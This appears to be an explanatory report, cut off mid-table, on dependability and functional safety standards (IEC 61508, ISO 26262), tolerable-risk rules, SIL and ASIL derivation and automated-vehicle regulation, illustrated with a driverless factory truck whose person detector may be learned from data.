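# Dependability and functional safety standards for software that is learned

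## When does a computer system count as dependable?

Dependability is a system's ability to keep the frequency and severity of its service failures within acceptable limits. Engineers use the word for telephone exchanges, railway signals, aircraft controls and other equipment that people have to rely on even though it will sometimes fail. Functional safety is a neighbouring field, concerned with the control and protection systems that keep machinery from hurting people. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262. Both fields grew up around hardware that wears out and software that programmers write line by line. Manufacturers now also put software that learns its behaviour from data into vehicles and machines, and it is not obvious how much of the existing standards and methods still applies.

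In 1834 Dionysius Lardner wrote, in an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, that the surest check on a calculation was to have separate computers (who were people then) do it independently, and that the check was even stronger if they used different methods. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, starts its history of the field with Lardner and continues through the first electronic computers, whose parts were so unreliable that designers duplicated them and compared the results. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on the field's vocabulary only in 1980. Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, published a synthesis in 1985 and edited a book in five languages in 1992. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, revised and extended the whole scheme in 2004.

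### How a fault becomes a collision

A driverless truck carries pallets around a factory. A program called the person detector uses images from a camera on the front of the truck to report whether anyone is in its way. When the detector reports a person, the brake controller must stop the truck before it reaches them.

Avižienis and colleagues define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which together form its environment. The truck is a system, and its environment includes the workers, the floor and the lighting. The detector and the brake controller inside the truck are systems too. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user can be a machine. Here the brake controller is the detector's user, and the service is a stream of "person" and "clear" signals. The detector's function is what its designers intend it to do, and its specification describes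 that function, for example "report any person within ten metres of the front bumper within a fifth of a second".

Suppose a programmer writes the detector by hand and gives it a list with room for sixteen objects. If a seventeenth comes into view, the program stores it over the first entry. This mistake in the code is a fault. The fault is dormant while it has no effect, which may be for years, because the aisles rarely hold that many objects at once. Then a delivery fills an aisle with crates, and the seventeenth object overwrites the entry for a worker. The fault is now active, and the list that omits the worker is an error, meaning a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.

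The detector then sends "clear" to the brake controller. The detector has now failed, because the error has reached its output and its service is no longer correct. For the truck, the detector's failure is a fault, which causes a new error in the brake controller, a stored value of "path clear". The controller leaves the brakes off, and the truck fails only when it does not stop.

Many errors inside a system never affect its external behaviour. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error does so depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, and on what the system does next. For example, if a truck's camera misses a worker, a laser scanner that also detects the worker could still stop the truck. If the worker walks off before the truck arrives, the system never uses the faulty data, and a later update overwrites it.

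The chain could be traced back further than the list. The programmer had some reason for choosing sixteen, perhaps an old manual, and somebody wrote that manual. The earlier paper *Fundamental Concepts* uses the concept of a fault to stop this regress. A fault is the cause that someone judges or supposes to lie behind an error, and the judgement depends on who makes it. A repair shop may stop at "faulty detector" and replace the unit, while the developer traces the error back to the list.

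On this account, a system fails when it departs from its intended function, even if it meets the written specification. Suppose the specification covers "persons standing or walking", and a worker kneels to pick up a screw. The detector outputs "clear", as the specification allows, and the truck hits him. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure and place the fault in the specification. They accept that people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, so failures "can be subjective and disputable".

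Specification faults are common enough to matter. An overview of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2022) cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, and in design and implementation in 15%. Those percentages represent about fifteen and five incidents, which are too few to support the exact figures, and the study covered only incidents that someone had chosen to investigate. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that machine safety depends mainly on careful programming.

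### Two definitions and their wording

The 2004 paper defines dependability in two ways. The original definition, which this report calls the trust definition, is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Under the alternative, which this report calls the failure definition, a system is dependable if it can avoid service failures "that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable".

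The trust definition covers older notions such as reliability and safety, and it requires that the trust be justified. A factory manager who trusts the truck because it has a reassuring colour has not shown it to be dependable. But the trust definition has no cut-off. Avižienis and colleagues observe that systems can fail and usually do, so somebody needs to be able to say whether a system that has failed is still dependable, and at what point it would stop being so. The failure definition supplies this criterion by counting a system as dependable even if it fails occasionally, as long as its failures stay within a limit.

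Dependability can be defined as delivering service that people can justifiably trust or as avoiding unacceptable failures, and a system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A truck that no one has ever tested might run for twenty years without harming anybody. It would satisfy the failure definition, but nobody would have grounds to trust it. Another truck might have an excellent test record, but from tests that, for reasons no one could have foreseen, left out the one condition that causes collisions. Trust in it would be justified by any ordinary standard, yet it would still fail too often. *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a later set of slides by Laprie, joins the two definitions with the word "thus", as if the second followed from the first, but that inference looks too quick. The first definition is about people's grounds for trust and the second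 is about what the machine will do, and most of the difficulty with learned software lies in inferring the machine's behavior from those grounds.

Avižienis, Laprie and Randell's earlier failure-based definition of dependability required a system to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe, and outages that last longer, "than is acceptable to the user(s)". The 2004 version omits outages and the reference to users.

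Dropping "to the user(s)" changes whose opinion could count. The factory's owner uses the truck, but a visitor crossing the floor receives no service from it and in this vocabulary is only part of its environment. Under the earlier wording, a truck that has one collision a year is dependable if the owner finds that acceptable, whatever the visitor thinks. That no longer follows under the 2004 wording, which does not say to whom failures must be acceptable. The 2004 paper leaves the acceptable number of failures to a specification and does not name the parties who agree on it.

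The loss of outage durations matters less, because the 2004 version still covers them under severity. Suppose two trucks have detectors that crash once a month, but one restarts in ten seconds and the other waits two days for a technician. The crashes are equally frequent, so frequency alone can't distinguish the trucks. The earlier wording distinguishes them explicitly by outage duration. In the 2004 version, the two-day outage counts as a more severe failure, because Avižienis and colleagues list outage duration among the criteria for grading severity.

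More puzzling is the conjunction. The 2004 paper has "more frequent and more severe" where it first defines the term, in section 2.3, and "more frequent or more severe" when it returns to the definition in section 4.1. Consider two trucks:

- Truck A halts for no reason twenty times in an eight-hour shift. Each halt costs a minute and hurts nobody.
- Truck B runs for 5,000 hours without a fault in its service and then drives into a worker.

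Truck A's failures are too frequent but not too severe, while Truck B's are rare but too severe. Read strictly, "and" makes both trucks dependable, because neither has failures that are both too frequent and too severe. With "or", both are undependable, which is surely what any factory would conclude. The "and" is probably a slip, since the paper uses "or" in its introduction and wherever it discusses the consequences of the definition. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, also uses "or". However, the "and" is in the passage that a reader looking for the definition will find first.

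The acceptable frequency of a failure depends on its severity, even though the two are joined by "or". Avižienis and colleagues describe a practice of sorting the ways a system can fail into severity levels and setting a maximum acceptable probability for each. The factory may allow two needless halts a shift and one bumped pallet a month, with a far lower limit for injuries. Truck B's collision is "too severe" in the sense that it happens more often than the factory allows for failures of that severity.

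A system that exceeds its agreed limits on service failures has a dependability failure, which the earlier paper calls a "meta-failure". A service failure happens at a particular moment, whereas a dependability failure is a condition of the system that people recognise from its service failures over a period. For example, each needless halt by Truck A is a service failure, and twenty a shift amount to a dependability failure if the agreed limit is two.

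A change in the limit can therefore make a system dependable or undependable, even if the system itself stays the same. The Advanced Automation System, an American air traffic control project, originally had a limit on complete outages of 3 seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as much. A system that was down for one minute a year would have been in dependability failure under the old limit but well within the new one. Avižienis and colleagues cite this case as a warning against unjustifiably strict limits, which raise costs and can cause a project to fail. They estimate that $1.5 billion was wasted on this one.

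### Attributes, and how they come apart

Dependability is a bundle. The 2004 paper names five attributes, and adds confidentiality where security is at stake.

| Attribute | Meaning in the 2004 paper | For the factory truck |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | it can start when a pallet is waiting |
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | it finishes the trip without a needless halt |
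| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | it does not run anyone over |
| Integrity | absence of improper alterations to the system | nobody has changed the braking distance by accident or malice |
| Maintainability | ability to undergo modifications and repairs | a technician can replace the camera and realign it |

Availability and reliability can differ widely. A detector that drops out for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time, but it never runs for two hours without interruption. A detector that runs for a year and then spends a month under repair is far more reliable, but it is available only about 92% of the time. Engineers usually count availability in nines. Four nines (99.99%) means about 53 minutes of outage a year, and five nines means about five minutes. According to Laprie, well-managed computer systems of the time achieved four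 nines, while older infrastructure, such as water supply and fixed telephones, achieved at least five.

Safety and reliability can conflict, as the two trucks show. Truck A is unreliable because it fails every 24 minutes on average, but it is safe because it fails by standing still. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. Truck B is reliable, going 12,500 times as long between failures, but its failure is catastrophic, with harm orders of magnitude greater than any benefit from moving pallets. In the limiting case, a truck with its battery removed would be perfectly safe but never available.

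Designers therefore have to trade one attribute against another, and the paper names availability and safety as a conflicting pair. Stopping a vehicle gives up availability for safety, but how well this works depends on the surroundings. A factory truck can nearly always stop safely, while a road car that stops without warning in the fast lane of a motorway has not failed safely, even if the same computer sent the same signal.

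Avižienis and colleagues sort everything engineers do about faults into four means, which the sixteen-entry list can illustrate. Fault prevention keeps the mistake out of the code, for instance through a programming language that blocks writing past the end of a list. Fault tolerance prevents the failure even if the mistake is present, as the laser scanner did. In fault removal, somebody would fill a test aisle with twenty crates, see the worker vanish from the list and correct the program. Fault forecasting estimates how many such mistakes remain and what they will probably do.

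"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (2004) groups fault prevention and tolerance as the means of providing a trustworthy service, and fault removal and forecasting as the means of reaching justified confidence in it. This grouping reflects the difference between the paper's two definitions of dependability, one based on avoiding failures and the other on justified trust. The paper reports that the field then regarded a probabilistic evaluation of safety with respect to accidental development faults as unfeasible, or as giving results that meant little, because there was no accepted theoretical basis for it. Assessors instead examined which methods the developers had used and how carefully they had applied them. The paper treats this practice as a consequence of that limitation, which is also the origin of the prescribed methods in software standards.

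### Other definitions in use

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (2004) quotes two competing definitions of dependability from standards of the early 1990s. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) used the word as a collective term for availability and the things that influence it, which are reliability, maintainability and maintenance support. Avižienis and colleagues trace that wording to the international body for telephony, whose members cared most about whether a caller got a line. A 1992 IEC draft on industrial measurement and control defined dependability as the extent to which a system can be relied upon to perform its tasks "exclusively and correctly" under defined conditions. Avižienis and colleagues find this definition much closer to their own because it rests on reliance. The word "exclusively" is also useful for safety, since a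 truck that does everything its owner wants can still endanger people nearby if it occasionally does something else as well.

The current definition in the IEC's international vocabulary, part 60050-192, is shorter than any of these. Electropedia, the vocabulary's online edition, gives it as the "ability to perform as and when required". It contains no threshold and does not mention failure, but the notes underneath partly make up for this. One describes an item as dependable when there is "justified confidence" that it operates as desired and meets agreed stakeholder expectations. Another leaves the requirements to the parties with an interest in performance.

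Those notes are recent. Electropedia's *dependability* (2015), which the IEC has since replaced, gave the same definition but described dependability as a collective term for "time-related quality characteristics". The newer text is closer to the 2004 definition based on trust. The vocabulary lists reliability, maintainability, supportability and the resulting availability as core attributes, but includes safety and security only "in some cases". IADC Lexicon's *Dependability*, from a glossary for the drilling industry, goes further and calls the term "mainly business oriented".

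Whether Truck B counts as dependable depends on the definition. It moves pallets on time for 5,000 hours but has one collision in that period. Its on-time operation is a fine record on the IEC's core attributes, so a purchasing department could correctly call it dependable. Under the failure definition, it is undependable if one collision in 5,000 hours is more than anyone accepts. A manufacturer's claim that a product is "dependable" therefore carries little information about safety unless the definition is specified.

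### The vocabulary of functional safety

In safety standards, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* takes both definitions from IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries. The moving truck is a hazard to the kneeling worker. The risk depends on how often workers kneel in the aisle, how often the truck fails to stop for them, and how fast it is going.

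IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so safety, like failure, is defined by what counts as unacceptable. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system or equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. The factory can also make people safer without relying on a computer, by putting a fence between the trucks and the workers or fitting a motor too weak to exceed walking pace. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, says that such inherently safe design is of primary importance and that functional safety is only one method of dealing with hazards. ISO 26262 has a similar focus for cars. *Functional Safety*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, describes the goal as the absence of unreasonable risks caused by malfunctions. That goal does not cover harm that software does without malfunctioning.

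A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. The truck's safety function is to stop before it hits a person. IEC divides the requirement for a safety function into functionality and safety integrity. Functionality is what has to happen, and engineers get it from a hazard analysis. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Safety integrity is how likely the system is to carry out the function when needed, and engineers get it from a risk assessment. A safety function can go wrong because the wrong functionality was specified or because the system doesn't carry it out.

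Failures of the control system also come in two kinds. A random hardware failure results from physical wear or chance. For example, a solder joint on the camera may crack after thousands of hours of vibration. Nobody can predict when a particular joint will crack, but a manufacturer with records on enough cameras can estimate the failure rate. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the specification, design, manufacture or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The sixteen-entry list causes a failure of this kind. Every truck with that software, new or old, will lose an object when a seventeenth appears, and a second, identical computer on board would lose it too.

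According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, but had to address systematic failures as well once they were working with complex systems. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic under this classification. How often a systematic failure occurs depends on how often the conditions that trigger it arise, which can change when, for example, a factory rearranges its aisles.

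### What a learned component is

A learned component, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that a programmer wrote, could replace the hand-written detector. Engineers collect, say, a million photographs, and people mark the persons in them. A training program then adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, so that its output agrees with the marks as often as possible. Such a detector has an error rate, the share of images on which it gives the wrong answer, even if the code contains no mistakes, the hardware is sound and the training went to plan. Training seldom removes every disagreement with the marks, and forcing it to do so can make the network worse on new images, which are the only kind the truck will meet. Some images also contain too little information to settle the answer.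 A worker in a dark coat in an unlit aisle may produce the same pixels as a shadow, and any rule that gives those pixels a single answer will sometimes be wrong. Engineers can set the detector to report "person" on weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer people but the truck halts for more shadows, but they cannot eliminate both mistakes. ("Error" has its machine-learning meaning here; in the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a wrong answer is a failure of the detector and an error in the truck.) The sixteen-entry list came from a line of code that a programmer could find and correct. There may be no such line when the detector misses the worker in the dark coat, and if nobody can write a full specification of "person" either, it becomes harder to say what the fault was.

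## Who decides how much failure is acceptable, and how does that become a number?

A detector trained on photographs will sooner or later miss somebody, so the factory has to decide how often that is acceptable. Safety engineers begin with a tolerable risk, which IEC 61508 defines as the risk that people accept in a given context under the current values of society. In practice, a regulator, a standards committee or the manufacturer sets the figure, often using a rule developed in Britain, France or Germany. EN 50126, the European railway standard, describes all three national rules in an annex, and engineers in other industries use them too.

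### British, French and German rules

British employers have a legal duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal gave the phrase its working meaning in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when part of an unsupported roadway collapsed. The judges held that an employer could decline a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers know this test as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

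The judges gave no figures. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, later supplied some for nuclear power stations, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries in 2001. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, traces the scheme's three regions of risk to the nuclear document of 1992. The boundaries between them are one person's chance of dying from the hazard in a year:

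- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is unacceptable.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

Suppose the truck exposes each of ten workers to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000. That is well inside the middle region, but the owner must still weigh the cost of reducing the risk against the benefit. Over ten years the group faces 0.002 expected deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so removing this risk is worth £2,000. The owner would have to buy a £1,500 laser scanner that removed it, and probably a £5,000 one too, because two and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. He could refuse to spend £200,000. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*,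 also say that whether a risk in the middle region is tolerable depends on this test. A company that treats the upper limit as its target therefore leaves out most of what the rule requires.

The French rule takes its standard from whatever the new system replaces, so it needs no figure for society at large. *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) describes the rule, called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB, "overall at least as good"), as requiring a risk no greater than that of an equivalent existing system. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) and an earlier guide, both from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for guided transport, explain that a decree of May 2003 made a version of the rule compulsory for urban trams, metros and similar systems. The current legal basis is a decree of 2017. If the driverless truck replaces forklifts that injured one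 worker every five years, it may injure workers no more often than that. The word "overall" allows trade-offs, so the truck could hit more people if it dropped fewer pallets on them. The rule also provides no standard for a machine that has no predecessor.

Germany's rule of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in rich countries is children aged about five to fifteen. The rule puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new technical system may not add noticeably to it. Engineers interpret "noticeably" as a twentieth of the rate, because they assume a person lives with about twenty such systems at a time. This limits each system to 1 death per 100,000 people a year.

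The rules can lead to different conclusions about the same truck. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 to each worker just meets the German limit. In Britain, that risk is a hundredth of the upper limit for workers but ten times the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so the owner would still have to show that it could not reasonably be reduced further. Under the French rule, the answer depends on how safe the old forklifts were.

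### From a tolerable risk to a SIL

IEC 61508 converts a tolerable risk into one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how reliably a safety function must work. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act, which for the truck means that a person is in the way and will not get clear in time. If demands come no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability that the function fails on a demand. If they come more often, or the function works continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

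| Grade | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

These bands come from the 2010 edition. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the date of the next edition. The grade also determines which methods developers must use when they write the software.

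Suppose that the truck has one demand every two years, that a person whom it fails to stop for has a 0.1 chance of dying, and that the factory adopts the German limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. With no detector at all, the truck would cause 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 deaths a year, or one every twenty years. The detector has to bring that down to the tolerable level:

demands per year × chance of failure on a demand × chance of death = tolerable deaths per year

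0.5 × *p* × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, so *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁴

The detector may fail on one demand in 5,000, which is SIL 3. (The whole safety function also includes the brakes and the wiring between them and the detector. The sum gives the detector the entire allowance, so a real design would have to leave some for those parts.)

Every input is open to argument, and changing just one of them can move the grade:

| Assumption changed | Permitted failures on demand | Grade |
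|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| A fence cuts demands to one in twenty years | 2 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| A heavier truck kills everyone it hits | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| The factory tolerates 10⁻⁶ deaths a year | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| The factory tolerates 10⁻⁴ deaths a year | 2 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| Twenty workers share the demands equally, and the limit applies to each worker | 4 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

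A smaller change is enough to put the detector in SIL 4. If the chance of death is 0.25 instead of 0.1, the detector may fail on only 8 × 10⁻⁵ of demands. Nobody has measured that chance for a truck the factory has not yet bought, and an engineer who writes 0.1 is probably making an educated guess to the nearest power of ten.

A limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths a year could apply to each of the factory's twenty workers or to all of them together. IGEM, the British Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers, distinguishes individual risk, which belongs to a specific person, from societal risk, which falls on a changing group such as the people in a rail tunnel at a given time. If the factory limits each worker's individual risk to 10⁻⁵ a year, the twenty together may face 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year. Keeping the total to 10⁻⁵ would require a detector twenty times better.

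When demands are frequent, the calculation uses the other column. Suppose somebody is in the truck's way once a week. One dangerous failure in ten is still fatal, so the factory can tolerate 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures a year, which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour when divided over 8,760 hours. That is again SIL 3, but only just. The detector now faces about 52 demands a year, so it must miss fewer than two people in a million, where before it could miss one in 5,000. Because the allowed miss rate can differ a hundredfold within the same grade, a detector sold as "SIL 3" may be far too weak for a busy aisle if its maker assumed a quiet one.

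### How a car gets an ASIL

ISO 26262 contains no step at which anybody writes down a tolerable number of deaths. Engineers take each hazardous event that a malfunction could cause and put it into three classes:

- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people probably survive) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that people may well not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (a situation that hardly ever arises) to E4 (one that takes up more than a tenth of operating time).
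- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm) through C2 (at least 90%) to C3 (fewer than 90%).

A table in the standard then gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the three digits gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

A driverless car travelling through a city at 50 km/h might have a detector that malfunctions and reports a clear road while a woman is crossing. The impact could easily kill her, so the severity is S3. People are on or near the road for much more than a tenth of a car's time in a city, so the exposure is E4. Nobody in the car can brake, and she has perhaps a second to jump aside, so the controllability is C3. The digits add up to 10, so the detector needs ASIL D.

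The grade drops if the circumstances change. If an attentive driver could brake in time in nine cases out of ten, the event would be C2 and the grade ASIL C. If the car drove itself only on motorways, where pedestrians are on the road less than 1% of the time, the exposure would be E2 and the grade ASIL B. The grade would also be ASIL B if the car were moving round a car park at a speed that causes only bruises (S1).

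An ASIL is a ranking of hazardous events, not a calculated risk. The classes that determine it are wide, and E4 covers anything from a tenth of the driving time to all of it. Two events with the same letter can therefore differ greatly in how many people they would kill, and you can't work out that number from the letter. ISO 26262 suggests hourly limits for random hardware failures, 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for both B and C, but engineers don't derive these from a tolerable number of deaths for the car in question. B and C would be unlikely to share a limit if the letters measured risk. The table still reflects a judgement about what society accepts, which a committee made once, for all cars, when it filled the table in.

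### What regulators accept for automated driving

The most popular criterion for driverless cars, positive risk balance, resembles the French rule, with human drivers as the baseline. An automated car meets it if, statistically, it causes less harm than human drivers do. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links the idea to a German government ethics commission that reported in June 2017. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) notes that people usually state the criterion in terms of deaths, and recommends counting injuries and perhaps property damage as well.

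A comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which drivers and roads it includes. National accident figures include people who were drunk, asleep or texting, so a car could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive adult. Motorways have fewer deaths per kilometre than the national average, so a car that keeps to them should also beat that average even if it drives no better than anybody else. *Positive Trust Balance* therefore asks for a comparison within the same operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system.

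Legislators have chosen different human drivers as the benchmark for automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the wording of United Nations, EU, German and British rules. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The German regulation contradicts itself. One passage accepts cars that add nothing to the usual risk of local traffic, another requires evidence that they are safer than human-driven ones, and a third withdraws the permit if danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". No moving vehicle could satisfy the third requirement. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk mentions only "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. Careful driving appears later, as one of the kinds of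 data that a manufacturer should take into account, so Nolte and colleagues are not quite right that the EU's benchmark is a careful driver.

That definition is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A footnote suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing such systems to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 robotaxis, each on the road for 5,000 hours a year, would run for 10 million hours and could kill one person a year. The figure is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, but SILs are based on the rate of dangerous failures of one safety function, not deaths from the operation of the whole vehicle. If one dangerous failure in ten killed one person, 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour would correspond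 to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour.

The footnote is not binding. Under the regulation, the manufacturer defines its system's acceptance criteria and may use other measures if it can demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. An approval authority then assesses the manufacturer's case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) kept this arrangement in March 2026 but added stricter terms for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, and the authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. This absolute requirement is feasible in a car park because the car, like a factory truck, can stop safely.

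The United Nations' forum on vehicle regulations approved the newest rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, describes two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both cover systems that do all the driving while switched on, and neither allows a system that keeps modifying itself by learning on the road.

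Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The technical regulation becomes binding only when a country such as Canada writes it into its own law.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the January draft's central principle, that the system must be free of unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The principle includes no figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of any single performance threshold. The careful driver has no fixed definition either. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS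 guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they determine that driver's level of safety, using whichever method suits their argument, with no method presumed better than another.

This flexibility has a practical justification, since a shuttle bus on a fixed route and a car on a motorway need different evidence. But it also lets the company that wants to sell the car choose the acceptance criteria first, and it makes results hard to compare. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that these criteria may be expressed as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or simply a positive balance, so checking a particular vehicle against them takes extra modelling.

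### Acceptable to whom?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long objected to judging acceptable risk by an average alone. In a hypothetical city, human-driven cars kill 100 people a year, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot or on bicycles. After automated cars replace them, deaths in cars fall to 20, but deaths outside them rise to 60. The total is down by a fifth, so the risk balance is positive. But walking and cycling have become 50% more dangerous for people who neither bought an automated car nor agreed to the added risk. *Positive Trust Balance*, which Koopman co-wrote, therefore calls for a risk target to take account of whether vulnerable road users face more risk than before.

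In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticize a car industry white paper that defines an acceptable risk as one that is acceptable to the developing company and also meets legal and social criteria. They acknowledge the legal and social criteria but say the definition seems to give developers "an outsized vote". The 2004 definition of dependability does not specify who decides what is acceptable.

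Nolte and colleagues reply that the existing concepts of risk are broader than Koopman and Widen allow. Harm can mean more than injury or damage, so an engineer can already count an unfair distribution as a harm, and they see little gain in adding a new term for it. That seems correct as a point about definitions, but it doesn't help the cyclist much, because the manufacturer still isn't required to count the shifted risk.

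The EU regulation gives a more substantial answer by setting minimum performance in particular situations, whatever the average. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If the pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The car must not rank the lives of people outside it below those of its passengers. Some of the cars in the imaginary city would fail these requirements. However, a car could pass every listed scenario and still be worse than human drivers at noticing, say, somebody who has fallen in the road.

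Defenders of the average can also point out that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and that each year of delay in the imaginary city means twenty more deaths. This is a good argument against banning the cars, but a weaker one for accepting them as they are, because the developer may be able to save most of the sixty by slowing the cars near crossings, with little disadvantage to anybody. The British rule would require the developer to try, since even a risk below the upper limit has to be as low as reasonably practicable. Treating imposed risks more strictly also has precedent in safety regulation. HSE's upper limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and the European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* includes society's sense of equity and fairness among the reasons for controlling a risk. A car that crawls past every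 pavement does provide less of the mobility that people want from it, and Nolte and colleagues think regulation should leave room for that trade-off.

An authority could insist that no group of road users be worse off than before. It would then have to decide how finely to divide people up, because with enough groups, some group will nearly always be worse off, if only by chance. It would also have much less evidence on each group. A fleet that matched the EU's indicative rate would have, on average, one death per 10 million hours of driving. If one victim in five was a cyclist, it would have one cyclist death per 50 million hours.

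## What do IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 demand of hand-written software?

The person detector can miss one person in 5,000 under the factory's calculation, which puts it in SIL 3. Engineers can use records of how often cameras and processors break to work towards that figure for the hardware, but a new program has no such record, and all its failures are systematic. A programmer who knew enough about the fault in the sixteen-entry list to calculate how often it would cause a failure would remove it.

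IEC 61508 gives no way to calculate a failure rate for newly written software. The introduction to its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer who has met every requirement, each based on industry experience and judgement, may nevertheless claim that the safety function achieves its target. SIL 3 determines how rigorously the programmers must work, but they never have to show by measurement that the program fails as rarely as the target requires. ISO 26262 uses its grades, the ASILs, in the same way. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes the ASIL as a degree of rigour that affects, for example, the choice of tests and documents.

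### Systematic capability

IEC 61508 rates the elements that make up a safety function, such as the detector program, on a separate scale called systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. Silmetric's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014), a set of training slides, quotes the definition of systematic capability as a measure of confidence that an element's protection against systematic failures meets the requirements of a given SIL.

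A SIL applies to the whole safety function. If stopping the truck is a SIL 3 function, the detector program will normally need SC 3. But a program with SC 3 can still be part of a function that falls short of SIL 3, for instance because the camera breaks too often. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 3 detector" blurs the distinction between the program's SC and the function's SIL. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of the standard, on which voting is due to close on 13 November 2026, is meant to make this distinction clearer.

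### From hazard to code and back

Both standards organize software development as a V. The developer works down the left side from general requirements to code, then up the right side, testing progressively larger pieces. Each test checks the software against the document from the same level on the left.

| Step down | Written specification | Test on the way up |
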